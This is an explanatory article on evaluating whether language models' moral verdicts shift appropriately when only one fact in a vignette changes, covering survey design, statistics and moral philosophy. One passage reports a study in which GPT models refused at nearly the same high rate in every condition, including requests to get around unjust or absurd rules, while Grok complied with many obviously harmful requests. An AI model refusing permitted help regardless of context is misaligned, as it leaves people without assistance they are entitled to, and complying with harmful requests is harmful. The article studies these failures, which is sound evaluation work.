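# Testing whether language model judgments shift appropriately when only context changes

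## What context swaps measure and who decides what matters

A context swap tests the judgment of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tester describes a case, asks for a verdict, changes one thing in the description and asks again. Millions of people already take moral advice from these models, and doctors, lawyers and content moderators use them at work, as Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. A right answer to one case is weak evidence that the model will judge the next one correctly, because the next case will differ in some fact that the model has to weigh properly.

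Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, give the example of a law-abiding citizen who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might do it for their own child. We can add a version in which the medicine is again for a stranger, but the smuggling happens on a Tuesday. Many people would judge the parent more leniently, but hardly anyone would change their judgment because of the day. A good judge of such cases needs both *responsiveness*, which means changing the judgment when a relevant fact changes, and *invariance*, which means keeping it when only an irrelevant detail changes.

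Social scientists call this kind of short case description a *vignette*. A feature the experimenter varies is a *factor* (who the patient is, what day it is), and its possible values are its *levels* (stranger or child, Monday or Tuesday). A context swap compares two versions of a vignette that should differ only in the level of one factor.

Meeting one requirement without the other is easy. Suppose the tester makes two swaps to the smuggling case, one to how ill the patient is and one to the day of the week:

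| How the model answers | Patient will die → patient has a cold | Monday → Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not smuggle", whatever the case | No change: fails | No change: passes |
| A new verdict after any edit | Change: passes | Change: fails |
| By weighing the illness against the law | Change: passes | No change: passes |

Some real models come close to the first row. The philosopher Seth Lazar's 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a study that asked models to help people get around unjust or absurd rules, with control cases in which a refusal was clearly right. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. Grok, from xAI, erred the other way and also complied with many of the obviously harmful requests. Either would look steady on an invariance test. Kilov and colleagues concede that their own test, which measures only invariance, would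 score a model that produced generic boilerplate as "perfectly invariant while exhibiting no sensitivity at all".

A model that follows any cue is harder to detect. Swaps that should soften a verdict usually add sympathetic words, so a model that softens its verdict whenever such words appear will pass many responsiveness tests. To detect it, testers need swaps that add equally sympathetic words that are irrelevant to the case.

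### Surveys, hiring audits and software tests

Sociologists were using context swaps to study human judgment long before anyone tested software this way. The American sociologist Peter Rossi developed the *factorial survey*, in which people judge vignettes that combine the levels of several factors. In the 1970s Rossi and colleagues had people rate the social standing of fictional households, each with a random mix of occupations, schooling and other traits. Because the traits varied independently, the ratings showed how much weight people gave to each one without anyone having to describe their own reasoning.

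The *correspondence audit* moved this idea from surveys to real markets. Researchers send employers or landlords matched applications that differ in a signal of identity, usually a name, and count the replies. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's résumé study is the best-known example. A factorial survey can leave open how much each factor should matter, but an audit is an invariance test, which assumes that one factor, such as the applicant's race, should not matter at all.

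Software engineers developed a similar method separately. They often cannot say what a program's right output is, but they can say whether and how it should change when the input changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language software with a method and tool named CheckList. An *invariance test* in CheckList makes an edit that should not change the output, such as swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline. A *directional expectation test* makes an edit that should change the output only in certain ways. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the software rate it as more positive. Neither test needs a person to label the right answer beforehand. In November 2019, Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the place-name swaps, and it gave a more positive rating in 34.6% of the tests that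 added a negative phrase.

A program that gave every tweet the same rating would pass both of those tests, because an unchanged rating is also "not more positive". A responsiveness test for moral judgment must therefore require the verdict to change by more than it does when the tester runs the identical prompt twice. Ribeiro and colleagues also draw only a limited conclusion from good scores. The commercial services in their study passed some simple fairness checks, which showed "just that they are not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

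### The standards of relevance

Every context swap requires someone to decide which features should affect the judgment. Everyone agrees that the name of a city is irrelevant to whether an airline passenger is angry, but moral cases are harder to decide. Researchers use several methods, all of them open to objection.

Testers can take the standard for what matters from a moral theory, a law or a professional code. MoralChoice, the set of dilemmas that Sauter and Schirmer adapted, builds on ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "Do not kill". Under a law against racial discrimination in hiring, a racial signal in a name should not affect the decision. Using such a standard lets the tester write down the expected result before running anything. But the score then measures agreement with the chosen authority, and someone who rejects that authority has no reason to call a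 model wrong for disagreeing with it. Laws also differ between countries, and a professional code covers only its own profession. Some rules are bad. Lazar counts the ability to recognise when a rule lacks authority as a crucial part of competence, and a test that treated illegality as decisive would penalise models for using that ability.

Agreement among human judges looks like a less dogmatic standard, but it may count too much as relevant. The tester calls a fact relevant if most people find that it changes the case, and all sorts of things influence people. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so, and others that link disgusting stimuli to disapproval of gay marriage. The cinnamon and lawnmower studies measured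 helping, not verdicts on a case, and critics dispute the validity of experiments in this tradition. But if even some of them hold up, a standard that counts whatever influences people as relevant would have to treat things like the smell of cinnamon rolls as morally relevant.

Pooling many people's answers does not fix this, and it adds another problem. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026), a survey of 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of language models, points out that different ways of pooling give different results and that the pooled judgments may well be inconsistent. For example, suppose three judges agree that smuggling is permissible if and only if a parent has a special duty to the child and that duty outweighs the law. Ann accepts both claims. Ben accepts the special duty but thinks the law outweighs it. Carla denies the special duty, though she thinks it would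 outweigh the law if it existed. A majority accepts each claim, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them, so a model trained to match the majority on every question would contradict itself.

A newer worry about human panels is that some of the responses may not come from humans. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses on online recruitment platforms may be compromised, and one study in which up to 45% of submissions involved language models. The first range is wide, which suggests that nobody has a good measurement yet. Testers can no longer assume that a cheap online panel records what people think.

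The least controversial standard is general agreement that a detail carries no information. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to change exactly one morally irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as the weather, the time of day or a minor hobby, without changing any relationships, intentions or outcomes. Shaw and colleagues put short emotional stories before the case, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They first removed extreme stories, such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse a person from their usual duties.

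Whether a detail is relevant depends on the case. Rain, for example, could matter in a dispute over a child left waiting outside but not in one over a will. Some of the details that Kilov and colleagues added would matter morally in other circumstances but not in the case at hand. They had GPT-5.4 write the additions, and it was also one of the eight models they tested, so a model under examination helped decide what was irrelevant. Two experts checked a sample and had reached almost total agreement by the thirtieth vignette. That is reassuring for details that most people would consider irrelevant anyway, but it would not help with features on which thoughtful people disagree.

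### Family ties and vivid suffering

The smuggler's child is a feature of that kind. Sauter and Schirmer treat closeness to the victim as morally relevant because psychological research shows that it changes people's judgments, and they build it into their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice. But they also describe a model's readiness to break rules for people close to the agent as a possible "partiality bias". Both descriptions have serious defenders. A strict utilitarian would call this readiness a mistake, because a stranger's life counts as much as the child's. A believer in special obligations would answer that a parent who feels no stronger duty to their own child misunderstands what being a parent means.

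People also disagree about whether vivid descriptions of suffering should change a verdict. Another of Sauter and Schirmer's variations adds emotional description, such as "terrified screams", without changing the outcome. One view is that the screams add no fact, so a judge who changes the verdict is only reacting to the wording. Others could reply that the reader learns from them how bad the suffering is, which the plain version left open. Shaw and colleagues avoid this dispute because their emotional passages are unrelated to the case.

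Sauter and Schirmer leave open how much a model should respond to such features, and suggest that the answer may depend on the model's job. A model used for legal work may need to stick to the rules, while a personal assistant may need to reflect its user's attachments and values. For contested features, it is therefore better to report the size and direction of the shift than to give a pass or fail. Leniency toward the parent is an error by a utilitarian standard but correct by one that recognizes special obligations, and measuring the shift doesn't show which standard is right.

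### Moral performance and moral competence

Checking whether a model's answers are good doesn't show whether the model based them on the right considerations. Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities make this point most fully in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. Their central distinction, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, is between *moral performance* and *moral competence*. Performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from the use of that knowledge on a given occasion.

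Haas and colleagues see three obstacles to testing for competence, one of which they call the *facsimile problem*. Models are trained on the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them, so a sound answer may only repeat someone else's. They propose writing questions that don't appear in any model's training data. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

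*Moral multidimensionality* is the problem that a case can involve many relevant considerations at once, mixed in with irrelevant ones. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The researchers propose a range of parameters, some relevant and some not, that testers can substitute into each question. This is very nearly Rossi's factorial survey with a language model as the respondent.

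The remaining obstacle is *pluralism*. UAB Reporter stresses that morality varies between cultures and domains, so culturally specific tests may be necessary. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* stresses that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one. If that is right, a changed verdict after a swap could mean that the model responded to the new fact, or that the new wording led it to answer from a different perspective.

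Context swaps bear on competence because competence depends partly on how the model would have answered if the reasons had been different, which no single verdict can show. A model that condemns lying to a spouse may be reciting. Recitation becomes a less likely explanation if the model also excuses a lie that keeps a surprise party secret, and if neither answer changes with the day of the week. The model could still be reciting, since any model will have read about the surprise-party exception many times, so swaps on unfamiliar cases are stronger evidence of competence.

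Even a model that responded correctly to every context swap might not be morally competent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models' moral choices fit a consistent ranking. It treats such consistency as necessary but not sufficient for one kind of competence, because a process with no moral content could also produce it. The same is true of correct responses to swaps. Some philosophers also reserve the word "competence" for agents with motivation, responsibility and concern for others, which no pattern of answers can establish. Swaps can support a claim of competence only in a weaker sense, that the model's verdicts depend on the right features of the case.

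### Reasonableness in place of a correct verdict

Most research has instead compared models' judgments with a reference standard. Of the 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts*, 52 did this, typically using the answers of crowd workers or experts. Only 28 looked at whether judgments were consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions, and 10 at whether verdicts fell within reasonable bounds.

Snoswell and colleagues think this emphasis is wrong in principle. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they argue that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Outside extreme cases, then, there is no single correct verdict for a model to match, and pooling people's opinions does not create one. People in a pluralistic society expect others to be reasonable rather than to hold particular views, and Snoswell and colleagues ask the same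 of a model. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range and be consistent across morally similar situations. It should be able to give adequate reasons for them, and any mistakes it makes should be reasonable ones. People can predict and cooperate with such a model even when they disagree with it.

Consistency across morally similar situations is the same as invariance. Responsiveness also fits the proposal if the tester compares verdicts with one another. Lazar calls this *coherence*: judgments about relevantly different cases should make sense together. If a model permits smuggling medicine for a stranger to treat a cold but forbids it to treat a fatal illness, a tester can tell that the model has made a mistake without knowing whether the smuggling is right. Swaps can also test the demand for adequate reasons. None of the surveyed papers checked whether the reasons a model gave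 were the ones that grounded its verdict. If a model says it allows the smuggling because the child would otherwise die, its answer should change when the child only has a cold.

Someone still has to decide what counts as an "acceptable range" and as "morally similar." A consistently cruel model would pass a test of consistency alone, so ruling it out requires a judgment about the acceptable range. But this takes much less agreement than choosing a correct verdict would. Two people who will never agree on whether to smuggle for a stranger can still agree, before the test begins, that the judgment should depend on the illness and not on the day of the week.

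## How a factorial vignette experiment is built and analysed

Suppose Maya promised to help a friend move house and did not turn up. A tester wants to know whether a language model's verdict on her depends on her reason for breaking the promise, which should matter, and on the day she broke it, which should not. The experiment therefore has two factors. Maya either went to see a film or had to take an injured neighbour to hospital, and the day is either a Tuesday or a Thursday. The model reads one version at a time and answers whether Maya acted wrongly. Maya and her results are fictional, but a real experiment follows the same steps.

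### Choosing and crossing the levels

Two reasons and two days make four versions, and the tester writes all four. This *full crossing* makes it possible to separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the day. If Maya went to the cinema only on a Tuesday and to the hospital only on a Thursday, a milder verdict on the hospital version could be due to the emergency or to the day, and no later analysis could separate the two.

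With more factors, full crossing soon becomes impractical. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, asked Americans to judge fictional presidential candidates who differed in eight attributes, such as religion, age and income. Those attributes allow 186,624 different candidates, but the 311 respondents rated only 3,466.

Market researchers, who call this kind of experiment *conjoint analysis*, traditionally solved the problem by testing a small, balanced fraction of the combinations. Imagine a third factor, whether Maya phoned her friend. Instead of all eight versions, the tester could use these four:

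- film, Tuesday, phoned
- film, Thursday, did not phone
- hospital, Tuesday, did not phone
- hospital, Thursday, phoned

Every pair of levels appears exactly once, so the fraction is balanced. But in these four versions, an effect of phoning cannot be distinguished from an interaction between the reason and the day. Hainmueller and colleagues instead drew each attribute at random for every candidate, so any combination could appear and they did not have to assume that interactions were absent.

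Some combinations of factor levels make no sense. If the third factor were whether Maya knew a week earlier that she would miss the move, the tester would have to drop the version in which she foresaw her neighbour's injury. In a study of immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues similarly described every doctor and research scientist as having at least two years of college. Dropping combinations limits the conclusions. Here, the tester could compare the film with the hospital only among versions in which Maya had no warning.

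Balance can also fail by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether five models treat applications for jobs, credit and urgent medical care differently when only the applicant's name changes. In a side test that reworded the instructions, their schedule for assigning names happened to put White names on stronger job applications. The applications given White names had averaged 3.39 out of 5 in the main test, compared with 2.96 for those given Black names. As a result, one rewording seemed to produce a 0.32-point penalty for Black names, which shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications.

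A balanced set of four versions covers only Maya's case. To learn about broken promises in general, the tester needs many vignettes (a missed school play, a lift to the airport that never came), each written in the same four versions. Sauter and Schirmer had 302 dilemmas, but not all of them allowed every variation. A dilemma involving only one person, for example, has no stranger who could be changed to a relative. Vohra and Ravikiran had just 12 applications in each of their three fields, which they concede is a limited basis for generalising to other applications.

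### Asking the question more than once

The tester fixes the question and the answer scale before running anything. A rating from 1 to 7 can show a small shift in a single answer, while a yes-or-no question needs repeated runs to produce a share, such as "wrong" in 80% of runs. The tester also needs a rule for refusals and unclear answers. If a model refuses more often in the hospital versions, excluding refusals could create or hide a difference between versions, so the results should include the refusal rate for each.

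Models often favour the first option, and small changes of format can also affect their answers. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites research in which moral judgments changed dramatically when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". Testers therefore vary the order and wording and average over the results. A preference for the first option raises the share of "wrong" answers in one order and lowers it in the other, so averaging largely cancels it out. Sauter and Schirmer used three forms of the question and both orders of the answers, and ran each combination ten times, which gave 60 answers for every version of a dilemma.

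Each run should start in a new conversation so that the model's earlier answers don't influence later ones. Hainmueller and colleagues had to assume this independence for human respondents, and they suggested ways to check it. Lin warns that some research software stores replies and returns the stored one when it receives an identical prompt, which would make any model look perfectly stable.

Repeating the identical prompt also gives the *noise floor*, the amount by which answers differ when nothing has changed. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* by running every baseline prompt a second time, with the same settings and number of repeats but new random draws. A shift that exceeds this floor could still be an effect of phrasing. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports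 that, in a test of how models use software tools, rewording the prompt moved one small Llama model's scores about 58 times as much as rerunning it.

Researchers can reduce noise by setting the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, but Lin points out that answers can still vary because of rounding in the computation and unannounced changes by the provider. Miller's more basic objection, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), is that the setting changes what is being measured. Suppose a model would call Maya's act wrong in 20% of runs in one version and 34% in another. At temperature zero it would always give its more likely answer, "not wrong" in both versions, and the difference would disappear. When the provider reveals the probability of each possible answer, Miller recommends using those probabilities directly. Otherwise he recommends more repeats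 at the normal temperature.

### The average effect

Here are the shares of answers that called Maya's act wrong, averaged over all the vignettes, orders and repeats:

| Reason | Tuesday | Thursday | Change from Tuesday to Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| Medical emergency | 0.20 | 0.34 | +0.14 |
| Change from film to emergency | −0.60 | −0.48 | |

The emergency lowers the share by 0.60 on Tuesdays and by 0.48 on Thursdays, an average of 0.54. Changing the day from Tuesday to Thursday raises the share by 0.02 for the film and by 0.14 for the emergency, an average of 0.08. So the reason strongly affects the model's judgments, as it should, but the judgments are also slightly harsher when the day is Thursday.

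Hainmueller and colleagues call this kind of average the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. To define it, let Y(t, r) be the verdict when the factor of interest has level t and all the other factors have the combination of levels r. Let E stand for the mean verdict, and let p(r) be the weight of each combination. The effect of changing the factor from level t₀ to level t₁ is then

AMCE = Σᵣ p(r) × [E Y(t₁, r) − E Y(t₀, r)]

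To calculate the AMCE, the tester finds the difference that the swap makes within each combination of the other factors, then takes the weighted average of those differences. The original definition also averages over rival profiles, because it covers people who choose between several profiles. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) accordingly defines the AMCE as a change in the probability that a respondent chooses a profile. A model that judges one vignette at a time has no rival profiles to average over.

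If the tester assigns the levels independently, the estimate is the difference between two means. Tuesday answers average 0.50 and Thursday answers 0.58, which gives +0.08 again. This calculation requires no theory of how the respondent reaches a verdict. Hainmueller and colleagues wanted this because people decide in many different ways, and it is at least as useful for a language model, whose workings nobody fully understands.

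The calculation requires the tester to control the levels. *MoCa* (2023) applied the AMCE to models' judgments of stories taken from earlier psychology experiments. Those stories were not randomly generated, and the paper acknowledges that the selection may have biased its estimates.

The average effect of the day depends on the weights p(r), which are easy to overlook. The figure of +0.08 gives films and emergencies equal weight. If nine out of ten cases were about films, the effect would be 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.14, or about 0.03. If nine out of ten were emergencies, it would be about 0.13. The three figures differ only because the mix of cases changes, since the model's behaviour is the same in each calculation.

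de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, show how much the mix can matter. They re-analysed an experiment in which American voters chose between fictional candidates, and being a woman made almost no difference in races for Congress. The experiment had given every combination of attributes equal weight, so two thirds of its Republicans were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights. Among the 296 real Republican legislators in the researchers' data, only three were. When the researchers weighted the profiles to resemble real politicians, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats.

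Changing the mix of cases alters the average only if the effect of one factor depends on another, as the effect of the day does in the table. When factors interact like this, no set of weights is neutral. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend equal weights unless there is a strong reason for others, and they warn that a researcher could choose weights that exaggerate a result. De la Cuesta and colleagues reply that about 88% of the articles in their review used equal weights without giving any reason. Equal weights are a sensible way to test whether a swap can change a language model's verdict, but a claim about how the model will treat its users should be based on the mix of cases those users bring.

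### Why a thousand repeats are not a thousand cases

Suppose the tester wrote 50 vignettes about broken promises and ran each of the four versions 20 times, for 4,000 answers. The effect of the day averages +0.08 but varies across vignettes, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The *standard error*, which estimates how much the average would typically vary if the tester wrote a new set of 50 vignettes, is 0.20 divided by the square root of 50, or 0.028. A rough 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, from 0.02 to 0.14. If the effect of the reason has a standard deviation of 0.30, its interval runs from −0.62 to −0.46.

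A tester who treated the 4,000 answers as 4,000 separate cases would get a much narrower interval for the effect of the day, from about 0.05 to 0.11. Asking about Maya alone, a thousand times in each version, would give nearly the same interval. That interval would be an adequate description of how the model judges Maya's story, but it would give no information about the school play or the lift to the airport, however many times the tester repeated the question.

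Miller's formula shows why. Applied to this experiment, with n vignettes and K repeats of each version, it becomes:

variance of the average = (variance between vignettes + run-to-run variance ÷ K) ÷ n

Adding vignettes reduces all of the uncertainty in the estimate, but adding repeats reduces only the part that comes from run-to-run variation. In the example, an unlimited number of repeats would narrow the interval only from ±0.055 to about ±0.05, while another 50 vignettes would narrow it to ±0.04. Miller describes a similar case, a test with right and wrong answers whose questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

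Lin uses an older name, *pseudoreplication*, for the mistake of counting repeats as separate cases, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that it inflates the apparent sample size. The effect can be large. When Miller re-analysed results from a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

The simplest remedy is to reduce each vignette to one number, such as its Tuesday-to-Thursday change, and analyse the 50 numbers. *Clustered standard errors* keep all the answers but allow for the fact that answers about the same vignette tend to be alike. A *mixed-effects model* does this by giving each vignette its own adjustment, called a *random effect*. For context swaps, the model needs a random effect for the size of the swap's effect as well as one for how harsh a vignette's verdicts are overall. Without the former, the analysis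 assumes that the swap has the same effect in every vignette, and the interval can be too narrow.

Hainmueller and colleagues clustered standard errors by respondent because each person in their surveys judged several profiles. Clustering by vignette is the natural counterpart when one language model answers everything. Drawing conclusions about language models in general is harder, because the sample is then the handful of models tested. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as a description of those models only, and considers clustered standard errors unreliable with fewer than about 20 clusters of any kind.

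Collecting only one answer per prompt also causes problems. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a researcher who treats a single answer as typical of its prompt will mistake some run-to-run noise for an effect of the prompt. Running many vignettes, with a moderate number of repeats of each, is usually the best use of a fixed number of model calls.

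The vignettes are not a random sample of real situations, and no formula can make them one, so the interval from 0.02 to 0.14 applies only to further vignettes of the kind this tester would write.

### Signed change, absolute change and flips

The average effect is a *signed* measure, in which increases and decreases can cancel. A tester can also ignore the signs and average the sizes of the changes, or report the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes. Sauter and Schirmer count a flip when the probability of an answer crosses 0.5. These measures can give very different impressions of the same swap, as three invented models show:

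| Share judged wrong, Tuesday → Thursday | Average signed change | Average absolute change | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the vignettes 0.90 → 0.60, the other half 0.60 → 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 | 0% |
| All vignettes 0.48 → 0.52 | +0.04 | 0.04 | 100% |
| All vignettes 0.95 → 0.55 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0% |

The first model's judgments are highly unstable, but the average effect is zero. The second model's judgments barely change, but they flip every time because they started near the dividing line. The third model's judgments become far more lenient on Thursdays, but none flip. A flip rate therefore depends partly on how many cases start near the dividing line, which is why Sauter and Schirmer also report the share of dilemmas close to 0.5.

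The right measure depends on the claim. A claim of bias against a group needs the signed change, because bias has a direction. A claim of invariance needs the absolute change, because a model that is harsher on Thursdays in some cases and milder in others is still reacting to the day. Flips matter most when someone will act on the verdict. Blandfort and colleagues added short cues that urged a model toward one of two options. They also needed the signed change, because a cue can push a model away from the option it favours. They ran each case without a cue and with a cue for each side, and recorded whether each shift followed its cue.

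Noise alone pushes absolute change and flip rate above zero. If a model calls an act wrong in 80% of runs, two runs of the identical prompt will give different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Averaging 20 runs on each side helps, but the two shares of "wrong" answers will still differ by about 0.10 on average. These chance differences cancel in a signed average over many vignettes, but an absolute average counts them all as change.

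The remedy is to compute the same measure on pairs of identical prompts, with the same number of repeats, and compare the two results. However, subtracting the identical-prompt result from the original does not give the true change. If a swap really lowered the share from 0.80 to 0.70 in every vignette, the average absolute change with 20 runs would be about 0.14. Subtracting the identical-prompt floor of 0.10 would leave 0.04, less than half of the real shift.

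### When no effect means something

A model passes a test of invariance when the experiment detects no effect, but a careless experiment can easily miss a real one. With five vignettes and a few runs of each, almost any model would appear to ignore the day of the week. A null result is informative only if the experiment would probably have detected a real effect.

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that the experiment would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%. It is roughly 2.8 standard errors. In the 50-vignette experiment it is 0.08, so the experiment would usually miss a true effect of 0.04. Detecting that effect with 80% probability would take about 200 vignettes. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation for comparisons between models. Lin warns that sample size should be counted in independent units, not answers, because applying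 a standard formula to a model's unusually uniform answers can make a tiny sample seem sufficient.

An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The tester sets a margin, say 0.05 in either direction, and checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it. Suppose a second model shows an effect of the day of only +0.01. With 50 vignettes the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.06, so the test fails, and the experiment has neither found an effect nor excluded one that matters. With 200 vignettes and the same spread, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.03, and the tester can say that any effect is smaller than the margin. Choosing the margin is a judgment about the application, because a shift that hardly matters in a chatbot's opinions could be serious in hiring. Vohra and Ravikiran used the disparities published in an earlier study instead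 of choosing a number themselves. They could exclude a ranking penalty of that size in hiring, but their data were too imprecise to do so in lending and medical triage.

These calculations assume that the analysis works. A *planted control* checks this by inserting a disparity of known size into the data and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in their triage rankings, they recovered 0.50 as 0.48 and 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Their analysis was therefore sound for large disparities, but the control gave little evidence that it could detect disparities as small as the published ones.

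Planting a disparity in the answers also doesn't show whether the model used the prompts. In the promise experiment, the effect of the reason provides that evidence. A model whose verdict falls by 0.54 when Maya has an emergency is clearly using the details of the story, which makes it easier to believe a finding that the day doesn't affect its verdicts.

A *placebo comparison* checks for the opposite failure, where an experiment finds effects that don't exist. For example, the tester swaps one film for another and runs the complete analysis as if the film were a real factor. Vohra and Ravikiran did this by dividing names of the same race and gender into made-up groups. If placebo groups differ about as much as real ones, the apparent effects come from the design. This check is broader than the noise floor because it also covers text editing and the way the tester combines the results.

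Running many tests also produces false alarms. If a model is invariant to 20 details and the tester checks each one at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The *Holm* correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% by requiring the strongest of the 20 results to pass at 5% divided by 20, the next at 5% divided by 19, and so on until one fails. The more lenient *Benjamini–Hochberg* correction limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the significant results, which suits a broad search for problems. Vohra and Ravikiran applied it to all 36 of their planned comparisons together. Corrections also make real effects harder to detect, so a result that is non-significant only because of a strict correction is weak evidence of invariance.

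A correction works only if the tester counts every test. Each extra prompt costs almost nothing, so a tester can easily try several wordings, settings and ways of reading the answers, then report the most striking combination. Lin therefore recommends publishing a plan before collecting the data. The plan should name one or a few main comparisons, to which the Holm correction applies, and label everything else as exploratory. It should also fix the number of vignettes and repeats, the treatment of refusals and the equivalence margin. The final report should disclose any prompts the tester tried and abandoned. For the promise experiment, the plan would state that the reason should lower the share judged wrong and that the day should change it by less than 0.05. The first model's result of +0.08 on Thursdays would then count against it, and the tester could not raise the margin to 0.10 afterwards.

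## When the weight of one fact depends on another

In the promise table, moving Maya's broken promise from a Tuesday to a Thursday raised the share of "wrong" answers by 0.02 in the film cases and by 0.14 in the emergency cases. The *interaction* between the day and the reason is the difference between those two effects, 0.12. Comparing the emergency's effect on Tuesdays with its effect on Thursdays gives the same difference.

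The average effect of the day, 0.08, is four times the effect in the film cases and just over half the effect in the emergency cases. A tester who looked only at the average would not learn that this model reacts to the day mainly when Maya has a good excuse.

Averages are most misleading when the effects have opposite signs. Suppose that, for another model, Thursday adds 0.10 in the film cases and subtracts 0.10 in the emergency cases. The average effect is zero, so the model would pass an invariance test based on that average, even though the day changes its judgment in every case. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) makes the general point that even a narrow confidence interval around zero shows only that a factor's average effect is weak, and its total influence may still be strong.

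The simplest remedy is to estimate the effect separately at each level of the other factor. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) examines whether language models can replace human participants in conjoint experiments. It tests interactions by measuring an attribute's effect only among profiles that share certain other attributes.

### What one pair of cases can prove

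Moral philosophers have long argued about how much a single context swap can show. In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels designed the cases to differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die. Smith's behaviour seems no worse than Jones's, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If typical killings are worse, it must be because of something else about them.

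Shelly Kagan criticised this kind of inference in *The additive fallacy* (1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan thinks it assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. Without that assumption, a factor that makes no difference in the bathroom case could still matter in other cases.

Kagan objects that someone could describe an equally well-matched pair of cases in which killing seems far worse. For example, a surgeon who kills a healthy visitor for organs that will save five patients seems to act much worse than one who lets a patient die while saving five others. If one pair could establish a general claim, so could the other, and killing would be both worse and no worse than letting die. Kagan also asks why the factors should add up rather than, say, multiply. If they multiplied, a factor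 could matter a great deal in most cases but not at all where another factor was zero. Frances Kamm defends a similar view, the *principle of contextual interaction*, which holds that a property can have different effects in different contexts.

Jonathan Dancy argues that a fact can even count for an action in one context and against it in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason at all. A receptive audience is an *enabler*, which allows the humour to count as a reason. If the remark is also offensive, that may be a *defeater*, which cancels the reason, and a gloomy mood that needs lifting may be an *intensifier*, which strengthens it. Tsu, in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, says that a statement's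 being a lie normally counts against making it, but may count in favour of it in a bluffing game. All these effects would appear as interactions in a vignette experiment.

The best reply in defense of contrast cases is that some reasons seem to have the same force everywhere. *Ethics without reasons?*, a discussion of Dancy's work, objects that Dancy's examples are not *ultimate* reasons, meaning reasons that don't depend on further ones. A joke's being funny, for example, may matter only because people enjoy it. It is much harder to believe that causing an animal to suffer sometimes doesn't count against an act at all. If a pair of cases varies only an ultimate reason, it is fair to expect the same effect in other cases until someone names a feature that changes it.

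A single pair can also refute a universal claim. If killing were worse than letting die in every context, Smith's behaviour would have to be worse than Jones's. So if the pair is well matched and the usual reaction to it is correct, Rachels has refuted that claim, though the pair cannot show that the difference between killing and letting die never matters.

Both conditions are open to dispute. Scott Hill argues that the pair is not well matched, because Jones could have either killed the boy or let him die, while Smith could not have merely let him die. Warren Quinn's objection is more useful to testers because it concerns the question they ask about the cases. Quinn thinks that killing is harder to *justify* than letting die, but that the two can be equally bad when unjustified. Similarly, the police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter your home without permission,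 but an unjustified break-in by the police is no less bad than one by a citizen. If Quinn is right, a language model could correctly rate Smith and Jones as equally bad but, when asked what would justify such acts, require much more to justify killing than letting die.

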